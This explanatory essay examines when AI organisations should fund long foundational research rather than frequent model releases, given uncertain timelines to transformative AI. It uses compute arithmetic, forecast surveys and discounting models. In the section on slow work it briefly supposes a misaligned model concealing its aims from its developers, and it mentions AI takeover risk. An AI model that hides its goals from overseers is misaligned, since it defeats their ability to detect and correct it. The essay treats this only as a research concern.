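# Long-term foundations or frequent product releases when transformative AI is expected

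## What does an AI organisation trade when it puts foundations before frequent releases?

An organisation that develops artificial intelligence has to divide its money, staff and computing power between foundational research and products. Foundational research is work on basic methods or understanding that isn't tied to a product and may take years to produce useful results. Product work delivers new models and services to customers, every few weeks at some of the largest companies. Industrial research has always involved this kind of division, but it takes an unusual form among people who expect AI to transform the world soon, because a five-year project may finish after the upheaval it was meant to prepare for. But an organisation that skips such projects may reach the upheaval with methods that nobody there properly understands.

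Foundational research includes capability research, which makes models able to do more, such as a long search for a way to train them on far less data. It also includes safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm, such as a long attempt to work out a model's aims from its internal workings. The two can cost the same, but a company will usually find capability results easier to sell.

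*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it, according to Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, so Karnofsky's more detailed version is useful. AI counts as transformative if it can do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It also counts if it can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or wages in 2016, at roughly the cost of human labour, or if AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons itself drives the transition. A system could meet one of these conditions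 while lacking many human abilities, so the term is broader than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

A person's timeline is their probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, such as a 20 per cent chance by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2045.

### A laboratory with 100 units of compute

Compute is computing power, which people in the field count in chips, in chip-hours or in money. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of it each month. Sixty go to inference, the running of finished models, mostly to serve customers. Forty remain for research and development. An update to the main model, which the laboratory could release next month, needs thirty of those: twenty for experiments and ten for the final training run, the one that produces the model customers get. Some of the researchers also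 want to start a three-year programme on a new way of training, which would take twenty-five units every month for thirty-six months. (These are invented round numbers, not measured shares.)

The programme and monthly updates together need fifty-five units a month, but the laboratory has only forty. If it starts the programme, fifteen units a month remain for updates, and each update takes two months instead of one. Over three years, the laboratory releases eighteen updates instead of thirty-six, and it may also lose things that are harder to count.

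Customer demand may disrupt the plan. If a popular update attracts more customers, inference rises from sixty units to seventy, and the research budget shrinks by a quarter unless new revenue buys more chips in time. Transformative AI may also arrive before the programme has produced any results. If it arrives in month twenty, the laboratory will already have put 500 units into that programme.

Chips are scarce even for the richest companies. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, according to the analyst firm Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. That month, Google (2026) closed its ageing Gemini 2.5 models to developers who had not already used them, saying this would help it keep enough capacity for old and new applications. Still, chips are the easiest resource to share out, since a manager can move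 them from one project to another and back.

Skilled people are hard to divide between long-term research and releases. The researchers who could lead a three-year programme are often the ones the product team wants for next month's update, and a team that breaks up halfway does not simply resume where it left off. A release also takes a lot of work beyond training the model. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it offered the model through six channels, including services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Six weeks earlier, the company had warned developers that code for Claude Sonnet 5 could break on Sonnet 5.5 in five ways, and had written a migration guide for them. Senior staff also have to settle the price, safeguards and date of each release, which takes time away from overseeing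 the long programme.

Revenue cannot buy more calendar time. In some projects, each step needs the result of the one before, and the number of such steps is the project's serial depth. Six successive experiments of six months each take three years, whether ten people work on them or a hundred.

### Three contrasts that people run together

Choosing between foundations and releases can mean choosing between research and product, between a long and a short horizon, or between building a model and releasing it. An organisation can favour foundations in one of these senses and releases in another.

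One team may do both research and product work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research in pre-training (how a model learns from large bodies of data), reinforcement learning (how it learns from rewards) and alignment (how developers get it to act as they intend). An advertisement is weak evidence of how basic that research was. But if the description is even roughly right, people working towards a product did a fair amount of research that an institute would call foundational.

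Horizon means how long work takes to pay off, and research can pay off quickly. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after it determined that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in the company's risk framework. Such tests are safety research that has to be finished before a launch. Product work can also be slow. For example, a data centre that will serve customers takes years to plan and build.

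The gap between building a model and releasing it was clearest with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, citing its ability to find flaws in software, and gave selected companies access to look for flaws in critical programs. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. It suspended access after three days and restored it on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic has continued to restrict some models. Fable 5.2 is open to any customer, while Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified. OpenAI likewise gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first and reserved its most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers.

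The distinction matters for the imagined laboratory because a model that stays unreleased has already used up its training compute. Withholding it saves some inference compute and staff time, but no resources go to foundations unless somebody decides to move them there. Slow releases are poor evidence of long-term research for the same reason. Constellation Research observed in September that OpenAI's release cadence had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. That is not enough to show a turn towards foundations, since additional safety testing accounts for at least part of Astra's delay.

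### Who faces the choice

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier laboratories, meaning they train some of the most capable AI models in existence. They sell access to these models, so like the imagined laboratory, they use much of their compute for inference and can lose customers.

A research-first laboratory is a company whose investors fund it to do research before it has a product. The press calls the recent ones "neolabs". Because such a laboratory has few or no customers, it can give nearly all of its hundred units to research. In exchange, it gives up the income that would let it carry on if its investors lost patience.

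Corporate research divisions, such as Google DeepMind, depend on a parent company's income and compete with its product groups for chips. Such divisions existed by 2016, when Karnofsky listed DeepMind, which Google had bought for $500 million, and Facebook's AI laboratory among several well-funded laboratories started since 2010.

Nonprofit institutes have no customers to lose, but they depend on grants and can seldom afford compute on the scale of a frontier laboratory. An institute that evaluates AI systems must still choose between testing each new model as it appears and developing better tests, which takes longer. Better tests also become outdated quickly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the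 best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them.

### How often laboratories release models

Release cadence is how often an organisation releases new models or products to the public. The launches in the table below come from dated logs that Anthropic and Google publish. The table leaves out models for images, speech, video and robotics, and models that only selected organisations could use.

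| 2026 | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 (5th), Sonnet 4.6 (17th) | 3.1 Pro, preview (19th) |
| March | – | 3.1 Flash-Lite, preview (3rd) |
| April | Opus 4.7 (16th) | – |
| May | Opus 4.8 (28th) | 3.5 Flash (19th) |
| June | Fable 5 (9th), Sonnet 5 (30th) | – |
| July | Opus 5 (24th) | 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (21st) |
| August | – | 3.7 Flash (13th) |
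| September | Fable 5.1 (1st), Opus 5.5 (22nd), Sonnet 5.5 (28th) | 3.8 Flash (2nd) |
| October, to the 13th | Haiku 5.5 (7th) | 4 Argon (13th) |

Fable 5.2, released in November, was Anthropic's twelfth model in about nine months, an average of one every 25 days. Gaps within a single line were longer, with successive versions of Opus six to ten weeks apart. Google's releases were less regular. It released three versions of its mid-sized Flash model between 21 July and 2 September. On 8 October, eight weeks after launching 3.7 Flash, it withdrew that version from new use and rerouted requests to its successor. But Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced as its most capable model, came nearly eight months after the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 4 Neon was available in one of the company's security tools by 23 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release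 notes* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and introduced GPT-5.6 two months later, at first as a limited preview, the news site 9to5Mac reported. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra came out on 26 October, according to *Versjonsmerknader* (2026), the Norwegian edition of OpenAI's release notes.

These counts can mislead, because outsiders cannot tell from a new version number how much training or research went into the model, and a company can raise its count by launching three sizes of a model on separate days. Some developers also release often for a reason unrelated to sales. Under iterative deployment, they release gradually stronger models so that they and society can learn from each one.

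### How far apart the forecasts lie

Whether three years is a long time depends on how soon transformative AI will arrive, and informed people disagree about that by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of a panel that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance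 by 2065, while the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

With the condition included, the experts' answers imply a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 per cent), so the chance passes one half some time after that. But the same experts gave an average chance of 35 per cent that AI's impact will match or exceed that of agriculture by 2040. That is closer to transformative AI, and it suggests that many of them expect very large changes before any system beats professionals at everything.

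The panel's dates may be too late. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation institute METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. However, software is only one occupation, and the panel was asked about all non-physical ones.

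*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of the Anthropic employees polled expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of US adults. Over half of the employees also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees in August, and Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in the same month, as NDTV reported in *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* (2026). The employees polled were about a quarter of Anthropic's workforce. They see the technology up close, and they also work for a company whose value depends on it.

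The gap between 2030 and 2050 doesn't measure how much Anthropic and the experts disagree, because the two surveys asked about different milestones. A system might make one great discovery in chemistry and still be worse than a good accountant at accountancy. The choice of milestone can change the answer by decades, even among the same respondents. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

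Individual forecasters also change their minds in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026). The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still, with a model built around another milestone, the "Automated Coder", meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

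If the imagined laboratory began its three-year programme in December 2026, it would finish in December 2029, about nine years before the expert panel's early date of 2039. But Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that some leaders of frontier laboratories expected AGI within one to four years, between early 2027 and early 2030. If those leaders are right, the programme will probably finish after AGI arrives, or only a few weeks before.

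## When is slow work worth doing before an upheaval of uncertain date?

A project that may finish too late can still be worth starting. A one-in-three chance of missing the date is a weak objection to the imagined laboratory's three-year programme if the programme would achieve ten times as much as the updates it displaces, but a decisive one if it would achieve only a little more. People who argue for slow foundational work therefore have to show that it can deliver something quick work can't, and that the result would be valuable enough to justify the risk of being late.

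### What only slow work might supply

Some decisions around the arrival of transformative AI may be impossible to undo. A company could hand important work to AI systems whose aims it has misunderstood, or a small group could use such systems to seize a government, and neither has an obvious remedy. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) mention a result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that when a technology could cause a disaster and its adoption can't be reversed, society should adopt it gradually and watch what happens. This result concerns adoption, so it supports foundational research only indirectly. Waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime, and safety research is one way to learn.

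Some research also consists of many steps that must be done in order, so nobody can put it off and then catch up by hiring. Kokotajlo argued this about safety research in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published in the summer. He sees even odds that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. He expects it to take more than a year to get an AI that is smarter than its makers to share their values, because the worst failures may be hidden. A model with the wrong aims could conceal them for as long as that served it, so its developers can't simply run it, see what goes wrong and patch it. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart a training run with a different design, and the delays add up. Kokotajlo doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but he is more hopeful about what they could do with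 the help of trustworthy AI researchers.

Nobody has measured any of this, and the number of steps in an unsolved problem is unknown. Kokotajlo relies heavily on the observation that people seldom finish deep projects in three months. But serial steps are easy to overlook. Until recently, the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI could improve itself left out the time needed to retrain an AI after each discovery. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added that step, which slowed the projected improvement. One of the group's three forecasters suspected that the model missed other such steps and imposed a six-month minimum on a quarter of the simulations.

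The case for foundational capability research usually rests on a different worry, that today's methods will stall. Investors in Flapping Airplanes, a research-first laboratory whose launch TechCrunch covered in January 2026, are betting that ways to train models on much less data are worth years of work. Kokotajlo is sceptical. He argues that people have often named barriers to deep learning, the family of methods behind current models, and that researchers have overcome each one within a couple of years. He regards inefficient use of data as the most plausible remaining barrier, but thinks it matters less for AI research, where a laboratory can generate huge amounts of data.

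Counting years alone understates the case for the investors' bet, because the programme is more likely to finish in time if its work is needed. If transformative AI requires a breakthrough that nobody has made, it will probably arrive later than the shortest forecasts, leaving time for a five-year programme to finish. If it requires no such breakthrough, the programme may finish too late, but the world will not have needed it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to safety research, because transformative AI could arrive soon and still be unsafe. A successful capability programme may even bring the date forward and leave safety researchers with less time.

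### Ord's advice to leave most direct research until later

In 2014, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential). His article for the Global Priorities Project, a research group with Oxford links, weighs five considerations. Only one favours delay, but he thought that one was very strong.

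Early work suffers from nearsightedness, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may discover that another part of the problem was more urgent, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. A safety team that began a long programme in 2014 would have done so three years before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

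The other considerations favour starting early. Course setting means working out which direction to take, and an early correction prevents more wasted effort. Ord used "self-improvement" to mean lasting gains in a person's or an organisation's abilities, such as those from a degree or better management, which are useful for more years if they come sooner. Growth is work that produces more workers or money later. He thought an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could easily yield a hundred hours of labour, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

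His remaining reason for starting early, and the one he was least sure of, was serial depth, meaning that some research steps have to be done one after another. A long chain of novel research clearly can't wait until the final year, but he couldn't say how many years ahead it needs to begin. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

Ord used a survey of 174 experts in which the median respondent expected a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. For a subgroup of leading researchers, the date was 2050. Since 25 to 35 years seemed to remain, he advised people to spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave most research on specific risks to the decades after. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He made an exception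 for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or would draw other scientists into the field.

Foundational safety research is hard to classify under this advice. The more it assumes about the eventual AI, the more it suffers from nearsightedness. A general theory of how a model's aims form might outlast several changes of design, while a catalogue of one model's internal parts might not. A long programme also trains researchers, which counts as growth even if its findings go out of date. The decade that Ord set aside for preparation ended in 2024, so by his schedule it is now time for direct research.

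### How much of a project's value survives

If a slow project takes L years and transformative AI arrives in T years, the probability that the project finishes first is P(T > L). If its result is worth V when it finishes first and nothing otherwise, its expected value is V × P(T > L). A quick alternative worth Q has almost no chance of being late, so the slow project is the better choice when V × P(T > L) is greater than Q.

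Early in 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 28 per cent chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive during the current US presidential term. He gave 35 per cent to the next term, 13 per cent to the one after and 24 per cent to all later dates. On this forecast, a project that finishes as the current term ends, in January 2029, has a 72 per cent chance of finishing before such AI arrives, and one that finishes in January 2033 has a 37 per cent chance. If a project is worthless unless it finishes first, the 2033 project must be worth about 2.7 times as much as an immediate result to justify the wait.

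Ord applied the same arithmetic to writing a book. He needs about five years from planning a book to seeing it have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five (his median date is 2038), so the book keeps 80 per cent of its value. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks most people in the field should concentrate on early dates, gives a 25 per cent chance that AI research will be fully automated in under two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance in under five.

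| Forecaster, early 2026 | What has to arrive | Project finishes | Value kept | Must be worth, relative to a quick result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | in 5 years | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | in 2.5 years | 75% | 1.3 times |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | in 5 years | 50% | 2 times |
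| Kokotajlo | AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | January 2029 | 72% | 1.4 times |
| Kokotajlo | AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | January 2033 | 37% | 2.7 times |
| Kokotajlo | AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | January 2037 | 24% | 4.2 times |

The rows use different milestones, so they are not strictly comparable. But the required multiples are smaller than the debate might suggest. Even on Greenblatt's dates, a five-year project has to be only twice as good as a quick one to be worth choosing. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that a best option needing five to ten years would still be the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

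These numbers went out of date quickly. In April, Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that matches top experts by about a year and a half, according to the *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026). His previous median was in 2030, so the imagined laboratory's programme, due to end in December 2029, would have kept between 50 and 72 per cent of its value. His new median falls before the programme ends, so the programme now keeps less than half its value. To be worth doing, its full value must be more than twice that of the updates it displaces.

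The calculation understates the value of slow work in some respects. A three-year programme usually produces something useful in its first two years, late results may still have uses, and capable AI might finish what people had started. But the calculation also ignores research overruns, which lower that value. Suppose a project due in January 2029 has an even chance of slipping by four years. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, it keeps about 55 per cent of its value, the average of 72 per cent if it finishes on time and 37 per cent if it is late, and the multiple it needs rises from 1.4 to 1.8.

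Finishing early also matters more for products than for safety research. A product earns money each year that customers use it. If transformative AI arrives in year five, a product that took one year to build has four years of use and one that took three has only two, so the slower product must earn twice as much a year to match the faster one, even though both were finished in time. The value of research on keeping AI under control may depend mostly on what people know when the dangerous system arrives. A result that comes one year before may be nearly as good as one that comes four years before, provided that developers have time to use it.

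### Whether early arrivals deserve extra weight

The survival calculation gives every possible future equal weight. Greenblatt thinks a given amount of safety work achieves more if AI arrives early, which people in this debate call the greater "leverage" of short timelines. Fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, so each extra researcher makes more difference. The danger is also greater, so there is more of it to reduce. Useful work is also easier to do for a world much like the present one than for a world ten years away, because researchers can test their ideas on systems similar to the ones that matter.

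He also argues that work aimed at early dates tends to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early. A team that builds monitoring for this year's models learns things it can still use in 2035, whereas a team halfway through a ten-year theory has much less to offer in 2028. If he is right, aiming early is partly a hedge, because the work is of some use whenever AI arrives.

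Slow work is harder to justify if safety work achieves more when transformative AI arrives early. Suppose it achieves twice as much (an invented figure) if transformative AI arrives during the current presidential term. Kokotajlo's 28 points for that term then count as 56, and the total rises from 100 to 128. Arrival after January 2033 still accounts for 37 points, now 29 per cent of the total. A project that finishes in January 2033 must therefore be worth 3.5 times as much as the quick result, up from 2.7 times.

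William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) that work aimed at an early upheaval does not obviously achieve more than work aimed at a later one. Their rough note, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A longer wait gives a field time to recruit, raise money and correct its ideas. They report that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates it would be between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments and other funders would also have had time to act, and might already have taken the best opportunities.

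They also point out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. They estimate that a future without takeover would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if full automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. Very early automation makes it more likely that a handful of people will end up with most of the power. They also rate 2045 below 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments such as China's to have more influence by then.

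MacAskill and Taylor turn this into a test by imagining a researcher who could cut the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point if transformative AI arrives in 2035. To do more good by focusing on a 2027 arrival, the researcher would need to cut the risk in that scenario by up to one and a half points. They think people who know the field well and can start at once may manage this, but funders probably can't, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. They conclude that work to prevent takeover has the most leverage if transformative AI arrives in two to ten years, and that work to improve a future without takeover has the most if it arrives later.

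These figures are not much firmer than the intuitions they are meant to check. The range of 30 to 50 per cent is the two authors' separate point estimates, each the product of several guesses. Their absolute values for the same future differ by a factor of three to five. The finding that the answer depends on who is asking is more useful. A window of two to ten years leaves room for a three- or five-year programme of foundational safety research, especially for a funder who can start several.

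Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, had already tried to quantify the question, partly in reply to Ord. He compared safety work for AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with work for AI that arrives "later", in the five decades after that. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Under that assumption, each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra year of work adds more if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have already worked on the problem.

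For the direct value of the work, this gives:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

S stands for soon and L for later. The left side is the value of a little extra work on the soon problem relative to the later one. On the right, p is the probability of facing each problem, n is how relevant today's work will prove to be, and r is the total effort people will have put in by the time they need a solution. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, which makes extra work on the soon problem about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought AI was far less likely to come soon.

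Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work attracts more work, so adding 1 per cent to all past effort keeps the total 1 per cent higher from then on. The comparison then uses the amount of work each problem has already received instead of total future effort. The researchers' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and weakly favoured more work for early arrival.

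The inputs are uncertain. Five people estimated how much more effort the later problem would receive in total, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. The direct-value model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. The most outdated input is probably the 0.22, since few forecasters would now call arrival within 20 years a fifth as likely as arrival in the following 50. If that ratio were one and the other inputs stayed the same, early work would be better under both models, by factors of 15 and 3. But the other inputs have surely changed too, because safety research has gained a great deal of money and staff since 2015.

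But "soon" in this model covers two decades, long enough for several five-year foundational programmes. A result that favours "soon" counts against Ord's recommendation to leave direct research to successors. It is not a reason to abandon a five-year programme, or other work that takes longer than a year.

The claim about transfer is harder to judge because nobody has compared how well the two kinds of work carry over. One critic of Greenblatt objected that believing in short timelines can do harm if the timelines turn out to be long, because companies such as Anthropic say they should build powerful AI first because it is near. Greenblatt was thinking mainly of safety work, where the claim seems more plausible than for capability research.

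### What fast growth does to a distant payoff

People who expect to be much richer soon put a lower value on money that arrives later, and this can make investors impatient with slow projects. In an essay that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain the effect with a standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, after inflation, and ρ is how much people discount the future simply because it is later, including for the chance that they will be dead. The growth rate is g, and σ measures how strongly people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. Someone who expects to be rich next year has little reason to save this year, so borrowers must offer a higher rate to attract money.

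With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 per cent, growth of 2 per cent a year gives an interest rate of 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, the three economists' benchmark for transformative AI that serves human aims, gives a rate of 31 per cent. Fear of AI that kills everyone would also raise rates, by raising ρ.

A payoff of 100 in eight years is worth 79 today at an annual discount rate of 3 per cent, and 12 at a rate of 31 per cent. An investor facing the higher rate would turn down nearly any eight-year research programme, however confident the researchers were.

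But the figure of 12 requires 30 per cent growth in each of the eight years. If growth stays at 2 per cent for five years and then jumps to 30 for three, the payoff is worth 38. If the jump comes only after the project has finished, the payoff is worth 79. The heavy discount therefore applies to projects that pay off after growth has taken off, and the survival calculation already excludes most of those as late. Multiplying a payoff by 37 per cent for the risk of lateness and then discounting it at 31 per cent a year largely counts the same thing twice.

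Chow and colleagues found little sign of the effect in markets. The 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, which they took to mean that investors either expected no transformative AI for decades or were badly wrong. That was a month after ChatGPT launched, so it is old evidence about what investors believe now.

Economists also disagree about whether interest rates would rise at all. Maresca (2025) modelled households that save because wealth will bring strategic advantages once transformative AI arrives. They accept lower returns from productive capital in exchange, but interest rates may still come under strong upward pressure well before any breakthrough. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a newer model by the same economist, in which the baseline interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero even as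 growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent.

This wouldn't necessarily help a research laboratory. In the same model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6 per cent to over 20, and a stake in an unproven research programme is much more like a share than a government bond. Discounted at 20 per cent a year, a payoff of 100 in eight years is worth 23 today. An organisation funded by investors could therefore face strong pressure for early results in either case.

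The amount investors will pay for a project can differ greatly from its value to society. The Ramsey rule includes a growth term because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. This justifies discounting the future revenue from a better model, but it is a poor reason to discount a method that keeps AI under control, since a richer world has more to lose.

The other term, ρ, is also different for society than for an investor. Part of it is the chance of dying before the payoff comes. An investor takes that chance as given, but the purpose of a large programme of safety research may be to lower it. The rest is impatience. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician the rule is named after, thought it was ethically wrong for a society to give less weight to later people's enjoyment. A foundation or a government can reasonably agree and fund work that no investor would,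 though it would still have to allow for the chance that the work comes too late.

### MIRI's decision that time was too short

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, worked on the foundations of AI safety for longer than almost any other organisation. Its researchers studied the mathematics of how an idealised agent should reason, make decisions and trust the successors it builds. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that the institute would prioritise policy and public communication. MIRI's leaders had concluded that safety research was very unlikely to succeed before somebody built AI smarter than people, and they wanted governments to agree to halt the development of such AI. MIRI continued some research, but the team working on the theory of agents left later that year.

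MIRI judged that transformative AI would arrive soon (a small T) and that the essential research would take a very long time (a very large L). The second judgement mattered at least as much as the first. Someone who shared MIRI's dates but thought the research would take four years, not several decades, would have had good reason to continue it. MIRI had reason to be pessimistic about L, because in 2020 it had described its main research push of the previous three years as largely a failure. Its change of course is therefore weak evidence that short timelines alone should make an organisation give up foundational work.

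Policy is slow too, since governments take years to negotiate and enforce agreements. But unlike research, it can change when transformative AI arrives. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have proposed a verified deal between the United States and China that would hold back superintelligence until about 2040, and they give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance. If it did happen, a ten-year programme of safety research that began today would finish about three years before that date.

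## Should long-term research wait for more capable AI?

If AI will soon do research much faster than people can, an organisation might do better to postpone its long programmes until then. A team that starts in 2026 could spend three years on results that a team starting in 2028 gets in a few months. Even if the slow project finishes well before transformative AI arrives, it might still have wasted its researchers' time. This concern applies to both capability and safety research.

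### How long to wait

In the 1990s, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), astronomers at the University of Arizona, asked whether someone with a big calculation should buy a computer at once or wait for a faster one. The paper is partly a joke, but its arithmetic is sound. If a calculation would take 40 months on a current machine, the buyer can wait two years, buy a faster machine and finish no later than a colleague who started immediately.

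Suppose a job takes τ years at today's speed, and the speed available to newcomers doubles every D years. Someone who waits w years before starting will finish after

T = w + τ × 2^(−w/D)

Waiting longer adds to the first term and shrinks the second. The total is smallest when one more day of waiting saves exactly one day of work, which happens at

w = D × log₂(τ ln 2 / D)

Waiting saves time only if τ, the time the job would take at today's speed, is more than D/ln 2, or about 1.44D, where D is the time it takes for speed to double. Under Moore's law, with a doubling time of 18 months, the threshold is 26 months, so a shorter calculation finishes soonest if it starts at once. For a ten-year job and a speed that doubles every year, the best wait is 2.8 years. The work then takes 1.4 years, for a total of 4.2 years instead of ten.

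But the astronomers' buyer is stuck with one machine, whereas a research team can usually adopt each better AI system as it appears. The team's speed then keeps doubling while it works, and it finishes after

T = D × log₂(1 + τ ln 2 / D)

For the same ten-year job, that is 3.0 years. A team that can upgrade never finishes sooner by waiting, because no work gets done in an idle month. Waiting lets a team finish earlier only when it can't upgrade its early work, for example if it has to commit to one design for a long training run.

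| Plan for a ten-year job, with speed doubling every year | Finishes after | Time the team spends working |
|---|---|---|
| Start now with today's tools and keep them | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |
| Wait 2.8 years, then keep the tools of that date | 4.2 years | 1.4 years |
| Start now and upgrade continuously | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Wait one year, then upgrade continuously | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
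| Wait two years, then upgrade continuously | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |

The better argument for waiting is in the last column. Starting now gives the earliest finish, but the first year of work moves it forward by only two months. If the team has something else valuable to do that year, it should probably do that instead.

Shorter jobs gain more from an early start. On the same assumptions, the imagined laboratory's three-year programme would take 1.6 years and about 490 units of compute if it began now. Starting a year later would delay the finish by five months and reduce the compute needed to about 310 units. The 180 units saved would be enough for six monthly updates.

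These figures depend on a steady doubling that speeds up every part of the job. Frenkel's *Simulations* (2012), which restates the astronomers' rule, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Research output may also grow less than the resources behind it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell points out that a second factory doubles the output of goods, but a second team that produces the same blueprint as the first adds almost nothing to knowledge.

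AI can't speed up some steps. If the ten-year job has to begin with two years of observation that no AI can shorten, starting a year later delays completion by six months instead of two months.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews with employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

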